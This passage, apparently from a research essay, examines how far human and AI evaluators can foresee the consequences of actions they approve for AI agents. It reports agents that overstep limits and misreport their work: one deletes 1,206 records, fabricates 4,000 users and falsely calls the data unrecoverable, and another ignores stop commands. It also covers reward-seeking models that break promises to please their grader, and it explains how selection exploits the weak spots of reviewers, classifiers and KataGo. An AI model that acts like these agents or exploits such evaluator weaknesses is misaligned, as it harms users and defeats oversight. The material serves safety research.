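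People can also prune, or ignore branches that seem unpromising. In *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022) used a mathematical model to work out how someone with limited capacity should explore a very large tree of options. They found that following a few branches a long way was usually best. A broad, shallow search was better only when good outcomes were rare and capacity was low, and then only slightly.

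But this strategy suits a planner better than an evaluator. A planner needs to find one good route and can then take it. An evaluator who approves an action leaves the next choice to the agent, so they also have to consider bad routes the agent might take. Suppose there are ten options at each step and the evaluator follows the two most likely, which have a combined probability of 90%. After five steps, the evaluator has covered only 59% of what might happen, and the harm could easily be in the remaining 41%.

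### How far people look ahead

Psychologists have measured planning depth (the number of steps people look ahead), mostly in games and puzzles. It gives a rough idea of how far ahead people try to see, but it isn't quite a foresight horizon, because people can look five steps ahead and be wrong about all of them.

Unaided people probably can't consider anywhere near 10,000 continuations. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) cites evidence that, with two options at each step, people do no better than chance at identifying the best outcome about five steps ahead, when there are only 32 continuations.

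In more complicated games, though, people look about as far ahead. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, 2023) studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 36 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The first five moves can be played in about 45 million ways. A model fitted to people's choices gave a planning depth of 4 to 6 moves, so players must have ignored nearly all the possibilities.

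Studies of chess, which has thirty-odd options at each turn, give similar figures. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) reports that classic studies found top players look 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average and 6.8 to 9.1 at most, although one study of grandmasters found an average of 13.8.

This is some of the better evidence for a single number. The formula implies that a person who sees five steps ahead with two options per step should barely see one step ahead with thirty, and people evidently do much better. But the comparison uses volunteers from one experiment and top players from another, and each study measured depth differently. Van Opheusden and colleagues also note that people's plans become vaguer after the first few moves, and that the estimated depth falls if the model stops searching once further search is unlikely to change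 its choice.

Practice increased planning depth in the four-in-a-row game, but slowly. Over five sessions, 30 participants gained about 0.26 moves of depth per session, or roughly one move in total. Their ratings rose by 90 Elo points, of which the researchers attributed 36 to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features of the board. In a separate experiment, people who had 20 seconds per move planned about 0.6 moves deeper than those who had 5 seconds, but they played no better, apparently because they overlooked more. An evaluator might likewise think further ahead and still miss a suspicious detail in a request.

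People who are new to a game look far fewer steps ahead. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play board games they had never played before. In 37 of 41 games, a model that looks one step ahead explained their moves better than one that looks about five steps ahead or one that moves at random.

Another 314 people watched recordings of these games, which paused partway through, and judged where the player should go next. The one-step model again fitted best. Judging someone else's next action is closer to an evaluator's job than playing is, but these onlookers had little at stake and nobody asked them to predict how the game would end. Late in the games, models that look further ahead explained the players' moves about as well as the one-step model. Collins and colleagues suggest that having fewer options left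 may have made deeper thought easier. That would be an effect of branching, but the difference between first-time and practised players looks larger.

How far people look ahead also depends on how far they need to. In their own experiment, Eluchans and colleagues analysed data from 65 people who had 60 seconds to find a path through all the "gems" on a grid without visiting any point twice. In some puzzles, going to the nearest gem each time was enough. Others required planning up to eight gems ahead. The researchers simulated planners that looked one to eight gems ahead. The planner that looked just far enough to solve the puzzle usually matched people's first attempts best, but people's choices became more erratic as the puzzles required more foresight.

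*Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* similarly reports that most participants planned fewer than two steps ahead in a two-step task but two or more in a three-step task. A researcher who had used only the easier, two-step task would have concluded that these people couldn't plan two steps ahead, when they hadn't made the effort. Measuring an evaluator's foresight horizon only on easy approvals could underestimate it for the same reason.

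People may also plan less deeply when they can reconsider often. *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* found that people choosing a path through a moving pattern of disks planned less deeply when they replanned more often, and vice versa. Stepwise approval gives evaluators many chances to reconsider. That can make up for a short horizon while the agent's actions are reversible, but not once the agent has done something permanent.

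### What people leave out

Pruning saves effort, but people sometimes prune branches that contain the best route. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to plan sequences of two to eight moves. Each move offered two options, each with a gain or loss. Some of the best routes went through a large loss to reach a larger gain. Volunteers tended to stop evaluating a route at a large loss, even when this meant missing a better total. In the best-fitting model, 40 of the 46 were more likely to stop at a large loss than elsewhere.

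In one three-move problem, volunteers accepted the large loss to reach the gain that followed. When the same three moves ended a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* later found the same pruning after large losses, with no difference between the two groups.

If evaluators do this, their horizon will depend on what they see first. They might refuse to let an agent take a website offline for an hour because they never consider the security repair that follows. The AI judges that undervalued heating a mug also missed a necessary early step, though there was no loss to put them off. This kind of pruning also doesn't protect against a pleasant first step that leads to a bad outcome.

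AI evaluators may have a different weakness, which is that they consider later moves but make little use of them. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same four-in-a-row game and examined the written reasoning of 14 of them. The deepest line of play a model considered averaged 1.8 moves, ranging from 1.0 to 3.5 across models. The researchers predicted the models' choices from this reasoning more accurately when they ignored everything after the first move. Deleting passages from the reasoning also suggested that the deeper moves had little influence.

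The comparison with people is rough because Chen and colleagues counted the moves in the models' text, while the human figures come from a model fitted to people's play. Most of the language models also date from 2025, and newer ones may plan better. Users of AI evaluators should still be careful about treating a long discussion of future consequences as evidence that the verdict takes them into account.

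### One lookahead number for each environment

Reinforcement learning researchers have had some success using a single number to describe how much lookahead an environment requires. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) define the effective horizon as roughly the number of steps an algorithm must search exhaustively to find the best next action, if it estimates the value of later steps by acting at random.

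Suppose there are A possible actions at each step. The algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, and after each one it continues at random to the end of the task, m times over. This takes Aᵏ × m attempts, which is the same as A raised to the power k + log_A m. The effective horizon is therefore

H = k + log_A m

for the values of k and m that make H smallest while still giving the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best way to do the whole task. With 10 possible actions, one step of exhaustive search and 100 random continuations of each, H = 1 + 2 = 3.

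Distant consequences don't necessarily make H large. Suppose every correct action earns a point, but the agent receives all its points at the end. Random continuations still score better on average after a correct first action, so H stays small. If only one sequence of actions earns anything, random continuations will almost never find it, and H is about as long as the task. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2.

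Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea by using H to predict how much training two common algorithms would need in 155 game environments. The predictions had correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 with the actual amounts, compared with 0.24 and 0.15 for predictions based on the full length of the task. These environments contained no chance events, but *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach to environments that do.

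This shows that one number can summarize how much lookahead a task demands. H isn't a property of any evaluator, so it is more like required foresight than a foresight horizon. A person also can't try out a live negotiation hundreds of times before approving the opening offer. H varies between environments, so each environment needs its own number. It can also change within an environment, because the algorithm may continue with a partly trained agent instead of acting at random. Similarly, an evaluator might need to look further ahead with one agent than with another on the same task.

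The examples suggest that approval decisions are harder when the harm requires one particular sequence of later actions, because imagining a few typical continuations probably won't reveal it. If a bad action makes most likely continuations worse, an evaluator may recognize it without tracing any of them in detail. Nobody has tested this on people.

### Harmless steps that add up

Whether an action is reversible can change during a task. If an agent asks to delete a backup and later asks to delete the original, an evaluator who considers each request separately might approve both, because either deletion alone would leave a copy. The data would then be lost. Deleting the backup makes deleting the original irreversible, but the evaluator might not be able to tell that from the second request.

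Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, discusses a real case of accumulated damage reported in Fortune. An entrepreneur spent several days using Replit's AI coding agent to build software on top of a contacts database. He set limits, the most important in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and made up 4,000 users to cover the damage. According to Huang, each step was plausible on its own, and none triggered a hard stop.

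The case is an imperfect example, because deleting 1,206 records is alarming in itself. The entrepreneur had authorized the task as a whole, and he might well have refused the deletion if the agent had asked. Huang's main point is that people authorize tasks while agents choose individual operations, and that nobody checks whether the operations together amount to what the person wanted.

The aftermath is just as relevant to required foresight. The agent falsely told the entrepreneur that the data were unrecoverable. If he had believed it and given up, a reversible mistake would have become permanent. An evaluator who relies on an agent to find out whether an action is reversible could be misled in the same way before approving it.

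Huang describes two other incidents in which noticing the problem wasn't enough. A researcher at Meta gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent it several commands to stop, but it continued until she shut down the process by hand. At Amazon, an AI coding tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Required foresight therefore includes the time it takes to notice the problem, stop the agent and repair the damage.

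Small risks also add up when the steps are unrelated. Huang imagines a log with 47 approvals and no indication of where they lead. If each approved action carried an independent 1% risk of lasting harm, the chance that at least one would cause it is about 38%. An evaluator could estimate each risk correctly, consider 1% acceptable each time, and still accept a total risk they would have refused at the start. Looking further ahead wouldn't solve this, though keeping a running total of the risk might.

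## Whether a horizon measured on harmless tasks holds for adversarial or novel behaviour

Suppose a company tests its reviewers on a few hundred ordinary agent tasks and finds that they judge consequences well up to ten steps ahead. Nobody in the test was trying to fool them, and an experienced employee would have recognized everything the agent did. The company wants to rely on this ten-step figure when the agent does real work.

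Real work could differ from the test in three ways. The tasks might be harder versions of the same thing, such as reconciling invoices from 400 suppliers instead of 40. The agent might do something novel, unlike anything in the reviewers' experience, such as reconciling the accounts by a method no accountant has used. Or its behaviour might be adversarial, meaning that the agent or its training selected the behaviour because reviewers misjudge it. For example, an agent might give a file of raw data a dull name because dull names get approved. This behaviour is neither difficult nor novel, and the agent needn't intend to deceive anyone.

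### Harder tasks of the same kind

Harder tasks should shorten a horizon in a fairly predictable way. In the item response model, the evaluator with an ability of 4 had a horizon of 20 steps for file management. If the real tasks were all one point harder on the same scale, the horizon would fall to 15 steps. A researcher can estimate this difference in difficulty by adding some hard cases to the test.

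Reviewing can also get harder while the agent's actions stay the same, because people stop paying attention. The AI company Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to use its programming agent, Claude Code, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval, so it had an interest in this result, but a decline this large would be hard to dismiss. OpenAI likewise reports that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, which it attributes to a lack of expertise, fatigue or both.

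The proposed replacement, called auto mode, is an AI classifier that blocks actions it considers dangerous, and its performance stayed flat however long the session lasted. But AI evaluators have trouble with harder cases too. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on 128 requests where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Anthropic had reported that, in real use, auto mode missed 17% of the actions it should have blocked. On the ambiguous requests, the miss rate was much higher, partly because the agent could do damage by editing files, which the classifier didn't monitor. That part of the gap has little to do with difficulty, and nobody could have found it by extrapolating from easy cases.

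### Novel behaviour

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Farquhar and colleagues recount that move 37 of the second game baffled top players, who at first thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. If those players had been approving AlphaGo's moves one at a time, they would probably have rejected that move.

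Novelty can make evaluators reject good actions as well as approve bad ones. A test that counted only harmful approvals would not have counted the experts' rejection of move 37 as an error.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent's incomprehensible strategy might be a good, undiscovered one, or a bad one that scores well because the designers' scoring rule doesn't work in such an unfamiliar situation. They don't think we can assume that people will notice when this happens or be able to tell which it is. In Go, the final score showed within hours whether a strange strategy was good, but a company that refuses a strange method of reconciling accounts may never find out whether it would have worked.

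Move 37 is a single famous case, so we can't infer from it how often experts misjudge novel actions or how much novelty shortens their horizon. A researcher could roughly estimate both by leaving some types of action out of the evaluators' training, then comparing their performance and horizon on those types with those on familiar ones. This would cover only mild novelty, since the researcher has to think of the actions first.

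Still, novelty alone is manageable because nobody has chosen the action to exploit the evaluator's mistakes. An evaluator who notices that an action is unfamiliar can slow down, ask for an explanation or refuse. But this caution also makes the agent lose good new ideas. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would find a move like AlphaGo's move 37 difficult or impossible to learn.

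### What selection does to a catch rate

Suppose an evaluator catches 98% of bad plans drawn at random, so a single bad plan has a 2% chance of passing. Now suppose an agent has 100 independent bad plans and can find any that the evaluator would miss. The evaluator's accuracy is unchanged, but the chance that it would catch all 100 is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, so the agent has an 87% chance of finding at least one that passes.

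Here is the chance that at least one plan would pass, for other catch rates and numbers of plans:

| Catch rate for random bad plans | 10 plans | 100 plans | 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Selection can also turn a long foresight horizon into a short one. In this invented example, the evaluator's catch rate falls slowly as the harm gets further away:

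| Steps until the harm | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching one random bad plan | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| Chance of catching all of 100 bad plans | 90% | 61% | 37% | 13% | 0.003% |

At a threshold of 90%, the horizon is 20 steps for random plans and 1 step for an agent that can pick the best of 100.

The calculation assumes that the plans are independent. If the 100 plans are variations on ten ideas, and the evaluator judges every variation of an idea the same way, the chance that at least one passes falls from 87% to 18%. If they are all variations on one idea, it is only 2%. Real plans probably resemble one another, so 87% is likely too high for 100 plans. However, an agent that finds a weak spot shared by many plans can keep exploiting it in different forms.

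The other assumption is that the agent can learn which plans pass. If it picks a plan blindly, its chance of success is 2%, however many plans it has. If it can only find out by trying, and the company shuts it down after the third refusal, the chance is about 6%. But during training an agent may get feedback on many thousands of attempts. It doesn't need to understand the evaluator, because training reinforces whatever passes.

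The cause of an evaluator's mistakes also matters. If a reviewer misses 2% of bad plans because their attention wanders at random, there are no weak spots to find, and a bad plan that passed yesterday has a 98% chance of being caught today. The more consistent an evaluator's mistakes are, the more selection among plans can exploit them.

### Whether reviewers have weak spots

Evidence on this comes from a browser game that Alex Wauters introduced in *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* (2026). Players have 60 seconds to approve or deny commands from an AI coding agent. Wauters analysed more than 40,000 plays, with 409,000 decisions, in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026). The average player missed about a third of the threats, but the rate varied a lot with the type of threat:

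| Type of threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive commands | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the computer's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out, or running outside code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

Players most often missed "npm run analyze", approving it 64.7% of the time. Like the "python3 setup.py" request, it looks routine but runs a script that, in the game, sends data to an outside address. The game even showed the script in a log just above the prompt.

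This allows a small test of the selection argument with real people. An attacker who picked one of the game's 37 threats at random would get past the average player about a third of the time. An attacker who had seen Wauters's statistics would always use "npm run analyze" and succeed nearly two thirds of the time. Selecting from just 37 ready-made options therefore almost doubles the success rate, so many of the players' mistakes must have been consistent.

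Professional reviewers might do better than people playing a game against the clock with nothing at stake. They might also do worse, because the players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. The testers in Anthropic's study weren't expecting threats and missed 86.4% of them. The testers and players saw different commands, so expectation may explain only part of the gap.

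Vigilance also led players to block safe commands. They blocked a harmless command to delete old build files 45% of the time. Wauters reports that 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Adding a second evaluator to cover the first one's weak spots helps less if both tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's figures, human testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and a classifier missed 11.0%, or 116 of 1,053. If their errors were independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, and both would have missed 9.5% of all the commands. The testers caught 6, so they and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, and both missed 10.4%. The difference is small here because the testers caught so few commands overall. Shared weak spots could matter much more with two good evaluators.

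### Excellent lookahead, fooled anyway

The best-documented case of selection defeating a far-sighted system also comes from Go. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations and estimates who would be winning, so it is a kind of evaluator as well as a player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, with unlimited queries to KataGo's neural network.

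KataGo, a Go program, beats the best human players in normal games. But an attacker that loses to human amateurs won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. The attacker had learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and letting the whole ring be captured, which KataGo did not foresee.

The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that playing against itself taught KataGo a way of judging whether groups of stones are safe that fails badly when the groups form rings. If so, looking further ahead is of limited use, because KataGo will misjudge many of the positions it reaches. This fits the view that information matters more than how far ahead an evaluator looks. A horizon measured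 in ordinary games would have been long and accurate, but it would not have protected KataGo from this attack.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other programs with the same weakness as KataGo. Human experts learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained used a different trick. It got KataGo, playing without search, to end the game too early. They blocked this with a simple rule and trained a new attacker, which discovered the rings. Tseng and colleagues then tested three more serious defences.

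KataGo's developer had added examples of ring positions to the program's training, and the improved program never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the improved program, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They also found an attacker with an unrelated trick that leads KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

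Next they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program reliably beat the earlier attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker won 42% of games even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games against the program at a weaker but still superhuman setting. The third defence, a Go program with a different type of neural network, was also vulnerable to rings.

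It is encouraging that the defences worked against fixed attacks. What they couldn't withstand was a fresh attacker with time to practise.

Human reviewers are harder to practise against because nobody can freeze a copy of one and play against it thousands of times, and reviewers can warn one another about a trick after seeing it once. Tseng and colleagues note that even amateurs easily learn to recognize the danger of rings. An AI evaluator in a commercial product is more like KataGo, since it stays the same between updates and an attacker may be able to query it cheaply.

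### When training does the selecting

Training on human feedback usually relies on a reward model, a program that predicts people's ratings. The agent can practise against the reward model any number of times, and behaviour that wrongly earns a high score may also fool people.

A well-known experiment from 2024 seemed to show this happening under ordinary conditions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made people approve their work more often. The evaluators became much worse at spotting errors, as the share of wrong outputs that they accepted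 shows:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only the questions the models got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison is fair. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so less effort doesn't explain the increase. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all the simple tests the evaluators wrote.

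The evaluators were judging finished work, so they lost skill at distance zero, where there is nothing to foresee. If training can cause this loss, it could probably lower the rest of the skill curve too.

However, the experiment's conditions may not have been ordinary. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model hadn't seen the stories at all, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. Many of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

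Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, the questions with a general reward model, using full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of the truth. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but the effect didn't return, so it may have depended partly on the older model. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real human judges also lack time and context.

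The human measurements are still valid, but they apply to a narrower case than Wen and colleagues claimed. They show what can happen when a model earns reward for being convincing and has little chance of finding the truth. Those conditions may be rare in ordinary training on short tasks. They could be more common when the evaluator has to judge distant consequences, because neither the agent nor the evaluator can check them.

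In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their work. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in one long training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

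They then gave the models a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish. This is how often they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version sided with its grader far more. A second test, in which models could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also taught the models that the grader and another authority preferred different styles of code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models' preference for the grader's style grew during training, though on some sets the increase was small or uncertain. Training that taught another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on programming tests raised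 its gap in favour of the grader's style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In a third model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

Someone who tested the late version while it believed that honesty would be rewarded would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. They might have predicted its behaviour accurately until its beliefs about the grader changed. Højmark and colleagues emphasize that a model that wants the grader's approval behaves identically to one that wants what its developers intend whenever those goals coincide. The goals usually do coincide on harmless tasks, so testing on those tasks is a poor way to find out which kind of model the reviewers are judging.

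The study doesn't show that any model fooled a reviewer, and released models go through safety training that the versions it tested did not. The study is therefore better evidence that an agent's behaviour can shift than that an evaluator's horizon will shrink.

### Why a measured horizon might still transfer

The best reason to expect the horizon to carry over to adversarial behaviour is that evaluators rely on knowledge of cause and effect, and an action's effects don't depend on the agent's motives. Deleting the only backup has the same result whether the agent is careless, confused or hostile. An evaluator who learned this on harmless tasks can apply it to all three. In Wauters's game, players were best at catching destructive commands whose consequences were obvious from the command itself.

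This argument is weaker when the consequences depend on what the agent does next. Opening a network connection may be harmless if the agent uses it to download a library and disastrous if it uses it to send out customer records. Reviewers who have only seen cooperative agents will expect the download. Their horizon should therefore transfer better when they predict how the task would go if they took over themselves, because that prediction leaves out the agent's later behaviour. When they predict how useful an action is given that the agent will carry on, much of what they learned from harmless tasks may be wrong. Researchers could easily measure both horizons with a cooperative agent and then with one trained to misbehave, but nobody seems to have done so.

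Tests can also include attacks. Anthropic asked Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert invented attacks into recordings of real programming work. Anthropic used the successful ones to improve auto mode, mainly by giving its classifier more information about the classifier's surroundings. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets of attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

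So the improvement carried over to new attacks, unlike the improvement from some of the Go defences. But Anthropic doesn't describe Apollo designing new attacks against the improved classifier, and attackers beat KataGo by adapting to each defence. A horizon measured on a fixed set of attacks applies to attackers about as skilled and persistent as the people who made those attacks. Tseng and colleagues measure a Go program's robustness partly by how much computing power someone needs to train a successful attacker. Researchers could similarly report each evaluator's horizon along with the number of attempts the attacker had.

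An agent may also recognize that an adversarial test is a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which models treated a stated grader preference as a trap and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted to see. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common this behaviour is. The behaviour is one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

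Developers can also reduce the amount of selection. MONA, for instance, removes the reward for setting up a trick that succeeds in a later step. Suppose an agent has 100 bad plans, 90 of which work only over several steps, and the evaluator's catch rate is 98%. If training can no longer select those 90, 10 remain, and the chance that at least one would pass falls from 87% to 18%.

The remaining plans work in a single step. In MONA's programming experiment, for example, the agent could write code that recognizes the expected tests and returns the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step tricks like this are often easier to detect.

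Random errors in approval can also have an effect similar to deceiving the evaluator when the agent always takes the highest-rated action, even if nobody intends it and every rating is made with ordinary care. Suppose 100 possible actions are equally good, and the evaluator's ratings contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-rated action will be overrated by about 0.25 on average, because it ranked first by luck.

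MONA also can't remove selection that happens outside its own training. An agent may have learned multi-step tricks in earlier training. In the invoice case, the person who planted instructions in the vendor's note can try many versions of the note and keep the one that works, no matter how the company trained its agent.

A company that uses its reviewers' verdicts both to train the agent and to measure the reviewers' horizon would have to measure the horizon again after each round of training, using behaviour from the newly trained agent. This is because training removes the bad behaviour that reviewers can see but may leave the rest. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones.

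## What a limit on agent autonomy needs from the measurement

Someone can accept that foresight horizons vary and still want a single limit, because a limit only has to be good enough to act on. The disagreement is then about how much horizons can vary before a limit based on one number becomes unsafe or wasteful.

Suppose a company sets a fixed limit on required foresight, which is how far ahead an evaluator must see to approve an action safely. The evaluator may approve actions within the limit, and all others go to a specialist. If the limit is longer than the evaluator's horizon, they will approve actions they can't judge. If it is shorter, specialists will spend time on actions the evaluator could have handled.

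### How much one number can hide

Horizons can range from minutes to days, so it makes sense to measure their spread on a log₁₀ scale, where one unit is a factor of ten. Suppose the typical horizon is 1 hour and the standard deviation across domains is 0.5 units. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, 95% of domains lie within 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98 units of the typical value, or a factor of about 9.5 in either direction. The 1-hour figure therefore covers domains with horizons from about 6 minutes to about 9.5 hours.

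A limit of 1 hour would be too long in half of those domains. A more cautious company might choose a limit that is too long in only 5% of them, which lies 1.645 standard deviations below the typical value. Here is what that costs for different spreads, with rounded figures:

| Standard deviation (log₁₀ units) | Horizons in 95% of domains | Limit that is too long in 5% of domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38 to 94 minutes | 41 minutes |
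| 0.3 | 15 minutes to 3.9 hours | 19 minutes |
| 0.5 | 6 minutes to 9.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| 1.0 | 40 seconds to 3.8 days | 80 seconds |

With a standard deviation of 0.1, a cautious limit is about a third shorter than the typical horizon, and few companies would bother with separate limits. At 0.5 the cautious limit is 85% shorter, and at 1.0 the evaluator can approve almost nothing.

How cautious a company should be depends on how much worse it is to set the limit too long than too short. If the harm from a mistake is proportional to the logarithm of the error, accepting a 5% chance that the limit is too long is right for a company that considers this 19 times as bad as a limit that is too short by the same factor. If most mistakes are easy to undo and the ratio is only 3, the company can accept a 25% chance. With a standard deviation of 0.5, its limit would then be about 28 minutes instead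 of 9.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. The 12 weather horizons that Buizza and Leutbecher measured for different quantities and regions have a standard deviation of only about 0.08 log10 units, so one number would do for most purposes. By contrast, METR found a 40- to 100-fold gap, or 1.6 to 2 log10 units, between AI time horizons for software tasks and for visual computer use. Nobody knows whether the horizons of evaluators of AI agents vary more like the weather horizons or the AI time horizons.

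### A test that divides the variation

Researchers could find out with a crossed test, in which every evaluator judges the same actions and the actions cover every combination of domain, action type and distance ahead. With 6 domains, 4 action types, 5 distances and 2 actions for each combination, each evaluator would make 240 judgements, and 40 evaluators would make 9,600. The median time per judgement with the best screen in the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues was 33 seconds. At that pace, each evaluator would need just over two hours. Researchers should spread the judgements over several sessions, because people stop paying attention.

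Two judgements at each distance are too few to read off one person's horizon for one kind of action, so a statistical model would have to fit all the skill curves together. It would treat the logarithm of each horizon *h* as a sum:

log₁₀ h = μ + e + d + a + (ed) + (ea) + (da) + r

Here μ is the overall average, and *e*, *d* and *a* are the effects of the evaluator, domain and action type. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, (ed) is positive if an evaluator has a longer horizon in one domain than you would expect from their general ability and the domain's general difficulty. The remainder, *r*, contains the three-way interaction and measurement error.

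The variances of these terms add up to the total variance, so researchers can work out how much each contributes. Here is an invented result:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 0.25 | 50% |
| Action type | 0.09 | 18% |
| Domain × action type | 0.05 | 10% |
| Evaluator × domain | 0.04 | 8% |
| Evaluator | 0.02 | 4% |
| Evaluator × action type | 0.01 | 2% |
| Remainder | 0.04 | 8% |

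The total variance is 0.50, a standard deviation of about 0.71. Giving each evaluator their own limit would remove only 0.02 of this variance. Giving each domain its own limit would remove 0.25 and leave a standard deviation of 0.5, as much unaccounted-for variation as in the example of the 1-hour horizon. Giving each combination of domain and action type its own limit would leave a standard deviation of 0.33, or a factor of about 4.5 in either direction. With different results, the company might find that one limit was enough, or that it needed to train its evaluators.

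This way of dividing variance comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists and medical educators use to check test scores. In one such study, *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021), ten anaesthetists each handled two simulated emergencies: a toxic reaction to a local anaesthetic, and malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous rise in body temperature and metabolism. Two trained raters scored each performance. The interaction between doctor and emergency accounted for 46% of the variance in scores for teamwork and decision-making, compared with 24% for differences between the doctors. Someone who did well in one emergency often did badly in the other.

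Eight other doctors handled the toxic reaction and a hidden haemorrhage. For them, the interaction fell to 15.5% of the variance, and the difference in difficulty between the two emergencies accounted for 45%. These percentages are rough because the groups were so small, and handling an emergency isn't the same as foreseeing consequences. But if evaluators resemble these anaesthetists, a horizon measured in one domain would poorly predict the same person's horizon in another.

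A test can also be good enough to rank evaluators without being good enough to set a limit. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) calculates two measures of reliability that capture the difference:

Eρ² = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²_δ)

Φ = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²_Δ)

In that study, σ²ₚ is the variance between patients. The relative error, σ²_δ, includes only the interactions that could change the patients' order. The absolute error, σ²_Δ, also includes anything that moves all their scores up or down together. A company needs a high Eρ² to choose its best reviewers and a high Φ to set a limit. In the invented result, a horizon measured for one domain and one action type has an Eρ² of 0.02/0.11, or 0.18, and a Φ of 0.02/0.50, or 0.04. The company would therefore learn little from it about which reviewers are far-sighted in general, and even less about how far ahead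 they can foresee.

Real measurements can be just as bad. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of the variance in a number meant to describe a language model came from the model, and that Φ was 0.014.

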